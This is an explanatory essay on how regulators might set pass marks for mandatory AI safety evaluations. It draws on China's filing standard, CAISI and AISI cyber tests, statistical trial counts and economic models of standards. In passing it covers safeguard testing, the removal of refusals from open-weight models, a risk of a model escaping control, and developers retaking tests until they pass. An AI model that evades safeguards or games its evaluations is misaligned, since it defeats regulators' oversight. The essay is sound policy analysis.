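# Setting the pass mark for mandatory AI safety evaluations when developers differ in capability

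## What is a pass mark for an AI safety evaluation, and how do developers differ?

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of the harm the model could do, or of how well its safeguards prevent that harm. The evaluation is mandatory when a regulator, or an industry body with power over its members, forbids developers from releasing or using a model without it. The pass mark is the minimum result the model needs. A higher mark requires the developer to do more safety work, or to provide more evidence that the work has succeeded.

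Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) places such tests within approval regulation, under which a firm may not sell a product until a regulator has approved it based on experiments on the product itself. American aviation authorities certify new types of aircraft this way. For frontier AI, meaning the most generally capable current models, approval regulation is still mostly a proposal. In *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the lawyer Jonathan Tam listed several congressional bills on audits and pre-release evaluation, none of which had become law by late November 2026. China, however, already requires a test before release and publishes a numerical pass mark for it.

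### One model's path through a mandatory evaluation

Since August 2023, China has required providers of AI services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, such as public chatbots, to undergo a security assessment and file with the state. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous account by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructs the procedure from official documents and spring 2024 interviews with lawyers who had guided companies through it. The company first completes an ordinary algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. For the second, much harder filing, it submits a report on its own tests, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords, and opens accounts through which provincial officials can question the model before launch. Some lawyers believed that outside agencies did this testing for the Cyberspace Administration of China,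 the internet regulator. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and the testers try again, sometimes over several rounds.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, sets the pass mark. At least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, which include incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, copyright infringement and unreliable answers in medical or financial services. The provider draws on a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it at least monthly. It also keeps at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, so a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive also does badly. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports a compulsory filing, and a company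 probably has little practical freedom to ignore it.

How strict a pass mark is depends on how much harm each failure could do, as well as on the percentage. With a pass mark of 90 per cent, a model can give 200 bad answers out of 2,000 and still pass. That may be acceptable if the bad answers are inaccurate or insulting, but it would be absurd if they were working instructions for making a pathogen.

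A model that passes may go online for the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China's periodic notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports that 1,245 services had completed filing by the end of October 2026. A further 955 applications that only call on a model already on file had completed a lighter local registration. These figures count services and applications, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes.

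In China, failing an evaluation mostly delays a company. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always change the model and try again, though some companies may have to keep doing so for a long while. The authorities publish only the successes, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate. Scholars have disagreed about whether the procedure amounts to a licence or only a registration. Bit Wise's evidence suggests that it is a licence for public-facing products, because officials can keep a model offline until it satisfies them.

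Failure could have more serious consequences under a draft US bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated in Congress. As CNA reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically test developers and their models. Developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it, and the department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. The certifier is the body that tests a model and declares whether it meets the mark. In the Chinese procedure the certifier is the state, acting directly or through contractors, while under the American draft private evaluators would do the testing and a judge would decide whether to suspend a model.

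### The mark and the threshold that triggers it

A pass mark sets how safe a model must be. It is easily confused with a capability threshold, which is the level of dangerous ability that triggers further requirements and so determines which models must meet a pass mark.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai with American models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model because its developer publishes the trained parameters. In one test, ExploitBench, a model tries to build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. CAISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Claude Mythos Preview completed 57.2 per cent of the available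 steps, GPT-5.5 40.7 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1 per cent and GLM-5.2 21.4 per cent. If a regulator set a capability threshold at 30 per cent (an invented figure), only the three American models would face further requirements.

Safeguards need a separate test, for which the evaluators left the publicly available protections switched on. On ten ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused to help. A pass mark for this danger might require a model's safeguards to stop such work in 95 per cent of attempts (also an invented figure), and GLM-5.2 would fail. A high ability score places obligations on the developer, which it meets by scoring high on safeguards.

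Some companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities directly, but lawmakers often prefer a proxy they can check before anyone tests the model. In Salvador's scheme, a model enters the certification process if its planned training would use more than some large amount of computation, and the requirements for release are applied later, item by item. He notes that computation may be a poor filter for separating safe models from dangerous ones. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft would cover a developer only if its models were very large and either its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. The draft uses a separate test for blocking a model, which is a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control would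 cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. In China, the trigger is the service's potential influence on the public, and a weak chatbot may have to meet the same 90 per cent standard as a strong one.

### How far apart developers are

Developers differ in three ways that matter for setting the pass mark. Model capability is how powerful a developer's model is, and so how much harm it could do without safeguards. Safety capability is how cheaply the developer can make a model safer. The value of release is what the developer gains by releasing the model to users.

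Model capability is the easiest of these to measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. The table gives selected scores from its May 2026 data, with the uncertainty range for each.

| Developer | Model | Index score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
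| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 150.2 | 147.0–159.1 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 147.6–157.1 |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of neighbouring firms is uncertain. The gap between open-weight and closed models is better established. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running collection of findings, put the average lag at around three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag at four months, or 8 points on the index, which it compares to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

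Newer figures, which cover only cyber ability, show a wider gap. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind closed models. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that the earlier GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten in its previous measurements. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) likewise placed Moonshot's newer model significantly below the most recent frontier models.

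In May, CAISI estimated a larger gap, judging DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, to be about eight months behind the frontier. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, and every 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than nine times in ten. The two organisations measured slightly different things. Epoch averaged over the leading open-weight models, while CAISI examined one model and included tests that no developer had seen. Four to eight months seems a fair summary of the gap for 2026, though the figure depends heavily on the tests.

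Safety capability is much harder to measure, because a test measures how safe a model is, not what it cost to make it safe. The available evidence is therefore indirect. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models it had tested, but still far more often than American ones. Safeguards may cost Z.ai more than they cost its American rivals, or Z.ai may have had less reason to buy them. A regulator would want to know which is true, because a strict pass mark may ruin a developer that cannot afford safeguards but only prompt one that has neglected them to add them.

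Safety capability also has more than one dimension. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 requests with an openly malicious cyber purpose, but helped with every exploit-building task when no malicious intent was stated. It also resisted attempts to hijack it while it worked as an agent better than other open-weight models did. Treating safety capability as one number is a simplification that is useful for theory but describes any actual company only crudely.

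Developers also differ in how they release their models. A closed developer can place filters between its model and the user and improve them every week. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, users who run it themselves can remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests, so the same level of protection becomes much harder to achieve and may be impossible. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* overstates the progress on capability, since open-weight models still lag by several months, but CAISI's results support its claim about safety.

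The value of releasing a model varies more between developers than either kind of capability does. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026, some 600 times as much. The comparison is rough, because it sets Z.ai's revenue for a past year against Anthropic's current rate, and Z.ai's revenue had doubled every year since 2022. Present revenue also understates what a release can be worth to a young company. Investors had raised Z.ai's market value from $7 billion in January to about $65 billion in July. Still, a three-month delay costs these two developers very different amounts, and the one with more to lose will probably fight harder over a pass mark.

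### Why strong models and cheap safety need not go together

The two kinds of capability are probably somewhat related, since money buys both, but they have different sources. Computing power, data and engineering make a model powerful, and a company without any of these can still download a powerful model. The download doesn't come with staff experienced in finding a model's weaknesses, or records of how people have tried to misuse it. Greater power can also make safety more expensive, because there is more dangerous ability to contain.

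All four combinations are therefore possible. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to combine strong models with comparatively low safety costs, if their better results on safeguards are a sign of those costs. GLM-5.2 is the nearest documented example of a strong model from a developer weaker in safety. CAISI rated its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, but its safeguards against biological misuse were much weaker than those of the American models. A developer that is good at safety can also have a modest model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro in CAISI's tests, and it presumably benefits from the same safety staff as OpenAI's largest models. Finally, a start-up or university group may have a modest model and no safety specialists. Even an easy pass mark could then be a heavy burden for the group, although its model poses little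 danger.

### What the regulator wants and what it can see

The regulator wants to keep down residual risk, the expected harm that remains once safeguards are in place. It also wants useful models to reach the public, and prefers not to make developers pay for safeguards that prevent almost no harm. If it knew each model's dangers and each developer's costs, it could weigh one against the other. But it can observe only computation, revenue, test results, and the documents that the developer chooses or is required to hand over. The developer knows much more than this, a situation economists call asymmetric information. It knows what another round of safety work would cost, which weaknesses its staff have found, how hard it has tried to fix them, and how much it stands to lose from a delay.

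Certification was an early proposal for dealing with hidden qualities in AI. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) appeared when the worry was largely about companies that professed ethical principles without following them. It draws on management research to distinguish two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can detect some, such as whether a system treats groups fairly, only through many observations. Others, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the system, are visible only from inside. A certifier can gather the observations or obtain the inside information, then tell everyone else whether the system meets the criteria. It can err by certifying a system that falls short or by rejecting one that meets the criteria. To reduce such errors, the paper recommends repeated assessment by independent assessors who collect their own evidence.

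The evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro show why independent testing matters. DeepSeek's own figures implied that the model was about two months behind the frontier. CAISI, which committed to a set of tests before seeing the results, estimated eight months. They disagreed about capability, not safety, but there is little reason to expect developers to be more candid about safeguards. Z.ai, for example, published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2.

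Certification nevertheless solves only part of the regulator's problem. Two models that both reach 95 per cent on a safeguard test would receive identical certificates, even if one took a week's work and the other cost its developer half its annual revenue. Cihon and colleagues recognised that certification criteria often fail to account for differences in circumstances, and they cited studies in which firms with higher revenues adopted standards more substantively because they could afford to. But a regulator that wanted to adjust its mark to developers' costs would have to learn those costs from the developers, who would have reason to exaggerate them if they expected a lower mark in return.

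Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that will produce it when the people subject to them have private information and pursue their own interests. A regulator applying it to AI evaluations would choose pass marks, and any fees or rewards attached to them, so that a self-interested developer either reveals what the regulator needs to know or does what the regulator wants without revealing it.

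## How strict should the mark be if there were only one developer?

Even with a single developer, the regulator has to decide how much harm it will accept and what test result would show that harm will stay below that level. It does not have to worry about fairness between firms or about rivals who might gain from a strict rule.

Regulators in other dangerous industries often start by deciding how much harm is acceptable. American aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes the same approach for AI, using risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity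 of harm that a regulator or company will tolerate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million a year on the chance that a model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths.

No test measures such a chance directly, so the regulator needs intermediate steps. Koessler and colleagues suggest tracing the paths by which a model's abilities could lead to harm. The regulator can then estimate the level of ability at which the harm would exceed the limit, and this becomes the capability threshold. The pass mark is how well safeguards would have to work to bring the harm back down to the limit.

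Choosing the limit is a value judgement about how to balance harms against benefits and how much the cost of safety work should count. An economist would raise the mark until the next piece of safety work cost more than the harm it prevented. A fixed limit is cruder, but a regulator can apply it without knowing the developer's costs.

### From a tolerable harm to a required result

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quantifies these steps for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, the expected annual harm is the number of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. The model's contribution is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, summed over all types of attack.

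One example is ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a firm's systems and demand payment. The estimate assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed and do $4 million of damage each, or $100 billion in total. It also assumes that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would lead to 10 per cent more attempts, and that 60 per cent of these extra attempts would succeed. The added harm is then 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Across ten types of attack, it comes to $67.9 billion a year, on top of the roughly $500 billion that cybercrime would cost anyway.

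This figure assumes that anyone can use the model through a public online interface. For other kinds of release, the paper multiplies it by an exposure factor for how much of the dangerous ability reaches the people who would misuse it.

| Kind of release | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
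| Vetted customers only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

The ranges arise because some attackers are harder to keep out than others. A petty fraudster will rarely pass an identity check, but a state intelligence service can pose as a legitimate customer.

The paper uses $1 billion a year as the tolerable level, a figure from Californian law. Dividing it by $67.9 billion gives 0.0147, so safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what unrestricted public access allows. The developer could choose its own mixture of identity checks, filters and monitoring, provided an auditor found that together they achieved that reduction.

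A regulator still has to turn the 1.5 per cent into a score on a particular test, and could get this badly wrong by ignoring repeated attempts. Suppose a filter lets through 1.5 per cent of harmful requests. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 78 per cent chance of getting through at least once. To keep that chance down to 1.5 per cent, the filter could let through only about 1 harmful request in 6,600. The pass mark for a single request therefore has to allow for how many times an attacker can try before the developer closes the account.

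### How much the cyber figures can support

The 60 per cent success rate comes from The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Anterola and colleagues treat the share of runs in which a model completes all 32 steps as its chance of success against a real company. This probably overstates the danger. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that the simulated network has no active defenders and that a model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiply together the chances of completing each phase of an attack, they get 8.4 per cent, about a seventh as much, and they don't resolve the discrepancy.

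They also credit Mythos Preview with six complete attacks in ten attempts and GPT-5.5 with two, but AISI obtained those results at different times. In April it reported three in ten for Mythos Preview, and its first result for GPT-5.5 was two in ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed six in May, by which time GPT-5.5 had reached three. The fair comparison is three to two in April, or six to three in May. With only ten attempts each, even a difference of six to two could be due to chance.

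The correction makes little difference to the estimated harm. With three successes in ten, the added harm would fall from $67.9 billion to about $59 billion. Even for a model that never completes the attack, the paper's estimate is $49.9 billion, because almost three-quarters of the total comes from phishing, simple fraud and ordinary malware and ransomware, which the simulation was not designed to measure. The developer of such a model would still have to cut exposure to 2 per cent. On these numbers, a model's result on the simulated attack hardly affects how strict the pass mark should be.

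Anterola and colleagues nevertheless propose a capability threshold based on it. A developer would need stronger safeguards once its model could complete the whole attack at all using no more than 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). They fix the budget because models get further with more tokens. They justify the threshold separately from the harm estimate, arguing that no model before 2026 completed the attack even once, so the first completions mark a real change in ability. To prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the standard method they use, a single success is enough to meet that requirement.

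Both April models would have crossed this threshold. OpenAI had a written cyber threshold, judged that GPT-5.5 had reached it, and introduced safeguards and a vetted-access programme. Anthropic's framework contained no cyber threshold, so the results for Mythos Preview triggered no formal step, although the model did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on the simulated attack. This difference is a good argument for a common threshold, but it does not show that Mythos Preview was less well protected, since a company can restrict a model without a written rule requiring it.

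The exact figure of 1.5 per cent deserves little trust. The $500 billion estimate for existing cybercrime could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would put the required exposure anywhere from about 7 to 0.7 per cent. The authors chose the number of attacks of each type so that the harms would add up to $500 billion, and they set the exposure factors by their own judgement. They count no benefit to defenders, which inflates the result, but they assume that existing criminals get no better at the attacks they already make, which lowers it. The $1 billion limit also fits poorly, because in Californian law it refers to damage from one incident, whereas the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

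The paper's only strong claim is that unrestricted public access would cause more than $1 billion in harm across the whole range of baselines. But $1 billion is only 0.2% of the paper's estimate of what cybercrime already costs, and almost any useful model would exceed a limit that low.

### Biology and automated research

Anterola and colleagues could not produce a number for biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. An attacker must get through all six, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, and help with an easy stage adds little. If would-be attackers already succeed at planning 90 per cent of the time, perfect advice on planning raises their overall chance by only a ninth. Models already get nearly full marks on existing tests of planning knowledge. The harder stages are obtaining materials,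 preparing the agent and delivering it, where physical obstacles and practical skill matter more, though laboratory automation may be reducing these barriers.

Cyber estimates can draw on records of real attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to provide a frequency for checking an estimate. The most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic's trials, in which people attempt parts of the task with and without a model. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without a model, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of two. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without margins of error, so both the rise and the fall may be due to chance. Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet defend a numerical threshold, and recommend that panels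 of experts estimate the effect of AI on each stage. Until such studies exist, a regulator that wants a biological pass mark will have to rely on judgement.

For models that automate AI research, the authors propose a threshold based on speed instead of expected harm, because nobody can say how much damage faster progress would cause. A model crosses the threshold if it causes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The authors reached this figure by reconciling OpenAI's framework, which refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months", with Anthropic's, which refers to twice the normal rate over a year. Three months at five times the normal rate produce fifteen months' worth of progress, twelve more than usual, and a year at twice the normal rate also produces twelve extra months' worth.

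Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index, the company's best score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 44 points a year. That was 2.66 times as fast as the earlier trend of 16 points a year. The baseline is shaky because it rests on two older Claude models. A faster rise may also come from more computing power rather than from AI doing the research, and a company could delay a release to make its progress look slower. The proposal covers only when further requirements should begin and includes no pass mark for the safeguards a developer would then need.

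### How much evidence a pass requires

Even a regulator that knows exactly what failure rate to allow sees only a limited number of test results, and a dangerous model may behave well in all of them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many clean results are enough, based on the harm from each of the two mistakes the regulator can make.

Let L be the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from needlessly delaying a safe one. Let O be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. Odds of 1 mean that safe and unsafe are equally likely. After testing, the new odds are O times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting those results from an unsafe model divided by the probability of getting them from a safe one. Release is the better choice when L times the new odds is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio must be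 at most 1/(L × O).

If a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe start out even, the results must reduce those odds to 1/100 before release. Kaur compares an unsafe model that does something harmful in 1 trial out of 100 with an acceptable one that does so in 1 out of 200. The probability of a clean trial is 0.99 for the unsafe model and 0.995 for the acceptable one, so each clean trial multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, reducing them by about half a per cent. Reaching 1/100 takes 915 clean trials in a row.

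A simpler calculation gives 459 clean trials. An unsafe model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 has less than a 1 per cent chance of producing that many in a row, since 0.99 to the power of 459 is just under 0.01. This calculation implicitly compares the unsafe model with one that never fails. Kaur's acceptable model sometimes fails, so a long clean run is a little surprising from that model too. Each clean trial is therefore only about half as useful for telling the two models apart, and the regulator needs about twice as many. Kaur's assumption is more realistic, because no current model is perfectly safe.

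With the same L and O, a harm that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many clean trials. A harm rate of 1 in 1,000 requires 9,204 and a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires 92,097. A rate of 1 in 100,000 requires 921,028, well beyond the 100,000 trials that Kaur takes as a practical ceiling. The filter described above, which may let through only 1 request in 6,600, would need about 61,000.

Disagreement about L matters much less. If a wrong release were 1,000 times as bad as a delay, the number of trials at a harm rate of 1 in 100 would rise only from 915 to 1,372. A regulator should therefore spend more effort on working out how rare a dangerous failure has to be than on refining its estimate of how bad one would be.

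These numbers assume that the trials are independent. Test-writers often produce many variations on one question, and a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest. Kaur gives the standard correction. If questions come in families of ten and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the regulator needs 1.9 times as many questions, or about 1,740 instead of 915. The questions must also resemble what attackers really ask, and adding more questions does not ensure that.

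Better testers can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose, as Kaur does for illustration, that a skilled team would break an unsafe model's safeguards in 90 per cent of its campaigns and an acceptable model's in only 10 per cent. Each failed campaign would divide the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, so three independent failures would provide more evidence than 915 clean questions. The hundreds of attempts within one campaign count as a single trial, because each depends on the one before. The regulator would also have to know the team's success rate against a model known to be dangerous, a rate that developers almost never publish.

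### False passes and false failures

A false pass releases an unsafe model, and a false failure holds back an acceptable one. If the pass mark were 915 trials with no harm, an unsafe model that does harm in 1 trial out of 100 would pass about once in 10,000 evaluations. But the acceptable model, which does harm in 1 trial out of 200, would pass only about once in 100 evaluations, so an honest developer would almost always fail with it.

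The same release rule can allow a few failures if the test is longer. In Kaur's example, each harmful result doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, and it takes 138 clean results to cancel that doubling. The table gives the largest number of failures the rule allows when L is 100 and the odds are even.

| Trials | Failures allowed | Acceptable model passes | Unsafe model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
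| 915 | 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2,000 | 7 | 22% | 0.07% |
| 5,000 | 29 | 82% | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 65 | 98% | 0.01% |

A longer test greatly helps an honest developer. Going from 915 trials to 5,000 raises an acceptable model's chance of passing from 1 to 82 per cent, while an unsafe model still passes less than once in 1,000 evaluations. On a short test, the regulator can pass more acceptable models only by also passing more unsafe ones. For common harms, where a trial may be just an automated question and answer, the regulator has little reason to combine a short test with a strict mark. For very rare harms, or when each trial takes days of expert work, it may have to.

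The table assumes that the developer takes the test once and has not tuned its model to pass. False passes become more common if the developer exploits the noise, for example by retaking the test until its model passes by chance.

### The inputs are guesses

The main objection to deriving a mark this way is that nobody knows the inputs. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber parameters as illustrative and give no biological ones. Nobody has measured L, and reasonable people's estimates of it could differ tenfold. A mark calculated from such inputs may look scientific when it is mostly opinion.

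Koessler and colleagues reply that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it writes the level down. The same is true of a regulator that sets a pass mark. Suppose it picks 500 clean trials because 500 is a round number. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, and starting from even odds that the model is unsafe, 500 clean trials divide those odds by about 12. By passing the model, the regulator acts as if releasing an unsafe model were at most 12 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If the harm is a serious cyberattack, few regulators would defend that ratio in public, so working it out gives them a reason to change the mark.

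This reply shows that a regulator cannot avoid taking a position on the inputs, but it doesn't help the regulator find the right ones. Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, and recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. They also warn that a strict limit gives developers a reason to produce low estimates of risk.

The odds before testing are especially open to this. If the odds that a model is unsafe are 1 to 9, the requirement falls from 915 clean trials to 478. If they are 1 to 100, L × O equals 1 and the rule permits release with no testing. A developer could sincerely believe such odds about its own model, so the regulator should set them from the record of earlier models.

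## What does one mark for all do when some developers find safety costlier?

If the regulator raises a mark that applies to every developer, the models that still pass become safer, but the developers with the highest safety costs give up on passing. They may then leave the market, cheat on the evaluation, or release their models where the regulator has no power over them. The best mark depends on how many developers give up and on what they do next.

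### An example with three developers

Suppose three developers have models that are equally useful and, without safeguards, equally dangerous. They differ only in safety capability, k. The low-cost developer has k = 4, the middle developer k = 2 and the high-cost developer k = 1. Safety, s, runs from 0 to 3, and reaching level s costs a developer s²/(2k). A safety level of 2 therefore costs the three developers 0.5, 1 and 2. Each step also costs more than the last, so that going from 1 to 2 costs three times as much as going from 0 to 1.

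Releasing a model earns its developer 1, brings society a benefit of 2.6 (including the developer's earnings), and causes harm of 3 − s. Society's net gain from one model is 2.6 − (3 − s) − s²/(2k). Developers do only what the mark requires, because nobody pays them to do more. With no mark, all three would release models with no safeguards, and society would lose 0.4 on each.

A developer will meet the mark only if doing so costs no more than the 1 it earns from release. The highest mark it will meet is therefore the square root of 2k, which is 2.83 for the low-cost developer, 2 for the middle developer and 1.41 for the high-cost developer. The table gives society's net gain from each model, assuming that a developer doesn't release its model if the mark is too high for it to meet. Totals are rounded only after adding.

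| Pass mark | Low-cost developer | Middle developer | High-cost developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 for all | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 1.29 |
| 2 for all | 1.10 | 0.60 | excluded | 1.70 |
| 2.83 for all | 1.43 | excluded | excluded | 1.43 |
| 2.83, 2 and 1 | 1.43 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2.13 |

The best uniform mark is 2, which excludes the high-cost developer. To keep that developer in the market, the regulator would have to lower the mark to 1.41. The developer's model would then add almost nothing to social welfare, because safety work would use up nearly all of its net benefit, and society would lose 0.42 because the other two models would be less safe. Raising the mark from 2 to 2.83 would also reduce welfare, since society would gain 0.33 from a safer low-cost model but lose the 0.60 that the middle developer's model contributes. Marks between these values do worse, because welfare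 rises with the mark until the next developer drops out.

The best uniform mark depends on how much benefit a released model brings, which is 2.6 in the example. If the benefit were more than about 3.01, the best mark would be 1.41 and every developer would stay. If it were less than about 2.33, the best mark would be 2.83 and only the low-cost developer would remain. Excluding a developer can therefore be the right choice, but we can't infer from this example how often it is.

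The example probably overstates society's loss from excluding a developer, because some of that developer's customers would switch to another model. Those customers would also bring revenue to their new supplier, which gives developers with low safety costs a reason to ask for a strict mark.

### What economists found in schools and professions

Economists studied this trade-off long before it came up in AI. Costrell (1994), in *A Simple Model of Educational Standards*, analysed how demanding a high-school diploma should be. In his model, employers see only whether a student has the diploma, so no student does more than it requires. Each student has a limit, the highest standard he or she would work to meet. Students whose limit is below the diploma's standard make no effort.

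A policymaker who wants to maximise total income should raise the standard until

1 − F(y) = f(y) × (y − y₀).

Here y is the standard, measured as the productivity of a student who just meets it, and y₀ is the productivity of a student who makes no effort. F(y) is the share of students who won't meet the standard, and f(y) is the density of students for whom y is the highest standard they will meet. The left side is the gain from raising the standard slightly, because everyone who still passes becomes more productive. The right side is the loss from the students who now give up.

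Suppose that y₀ is 1 and that students' limits are spread evenly between 1 and 2. At a standard of 1.5, half the students pass. Raising the standard by 0.01 makes each of them 0.01 more productive, an average gain of 0.005 across all students. It also makes 1 per cent of students give up and lose 0.5 each, an average loss of 0.005. The gain and loss cancel out, so the best standard is 1.5, which half the students fail. If their limits cluster symmetrically around the middle, as seems more likely, Costrell shows that more than half will meet the best standard. A policymaker who gives extra weight to those who fail sets the standard lower still.

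Costrell found that some variation among students lowers the best standard, but that further variation can raise it again if the policymaker is not very egalitarian. The same happens in the AI example. If all three developers had k = 2, the best mark would be 2 and all would meet it. If their safety capabilities were 2.2, 2 and 1.8, the best mark would fall to 1.90, the highest that the weakest developer would meet. If they were 4, 2 and 1, the best mark would be 2 again, because lowering it enough for the weakest developer to meet would do more harm than good. A regulator should therefore lower the mark a little to keep a developer that is slightly behind, but should not lower it a lot to keep one that is far behind.

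Most of Costrell's assumptions suit a mandatory AI evaluation, which also has only a pass or a fail and lets each developer decide whether to try. But a student without a diploma still does useful work, while a developer without a pass contributes nothing, or does harm if it releases its model anyway. Costrell's basic model also gives no weight to students' leisure, whereas the AI example subtracts developers' costs. Leaving them out would favour a stricter mark wherever developers could still bear the cost of meeting it.

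Some evidence from schools suggests that a minimum standard can also make those above it do less. Costrell cites Jonathan Jacobson's study of American states that introduced minimum-competency tests for graduation. The lowest-scoring fifth of students improved, but the middle three-fifths got worse. If AI developers responded the same way, a pass mark could weaken safeguards at companies that now do more than it would require. The parallel is loose, since the losses were mostly among college-bound students, whom Costrell's model leaves out.

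Economists disagree about whether stricter standards hurt those at the bottom. *The Impact of Educational Standards on the Level and Distribution of Earnings* (1998) presents a model in which they can raise the earnings of both the most and the least able workers. A stricter standard adds abler people to the group without a diploma, so employers think better of the whole group and pay it more. The effect could appear in a voluntary certification scheme, where customers may still buy uncertified models, but it would not help a developer whose government forbids it to release its model.

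Minimum standards for professions raise a similar problem. Leland's 1979 paper *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* considered markets where buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones. Both then receive the same price, so good sellers with better opportunities elsewhere leave and average quality falls. A minimum standard removes the worst sellers and can make society better off. Leland proved this only for some kinds of market and did not claim that a minimum standard was the best remedy. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, he acknowledged that certification, which informs buyers without banning anyone, would probably do better than licensing. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that a standard may or may not be desirable and showed that some of Leland's conclusions fail if suppliers' opportunity costs fall instead of rising.

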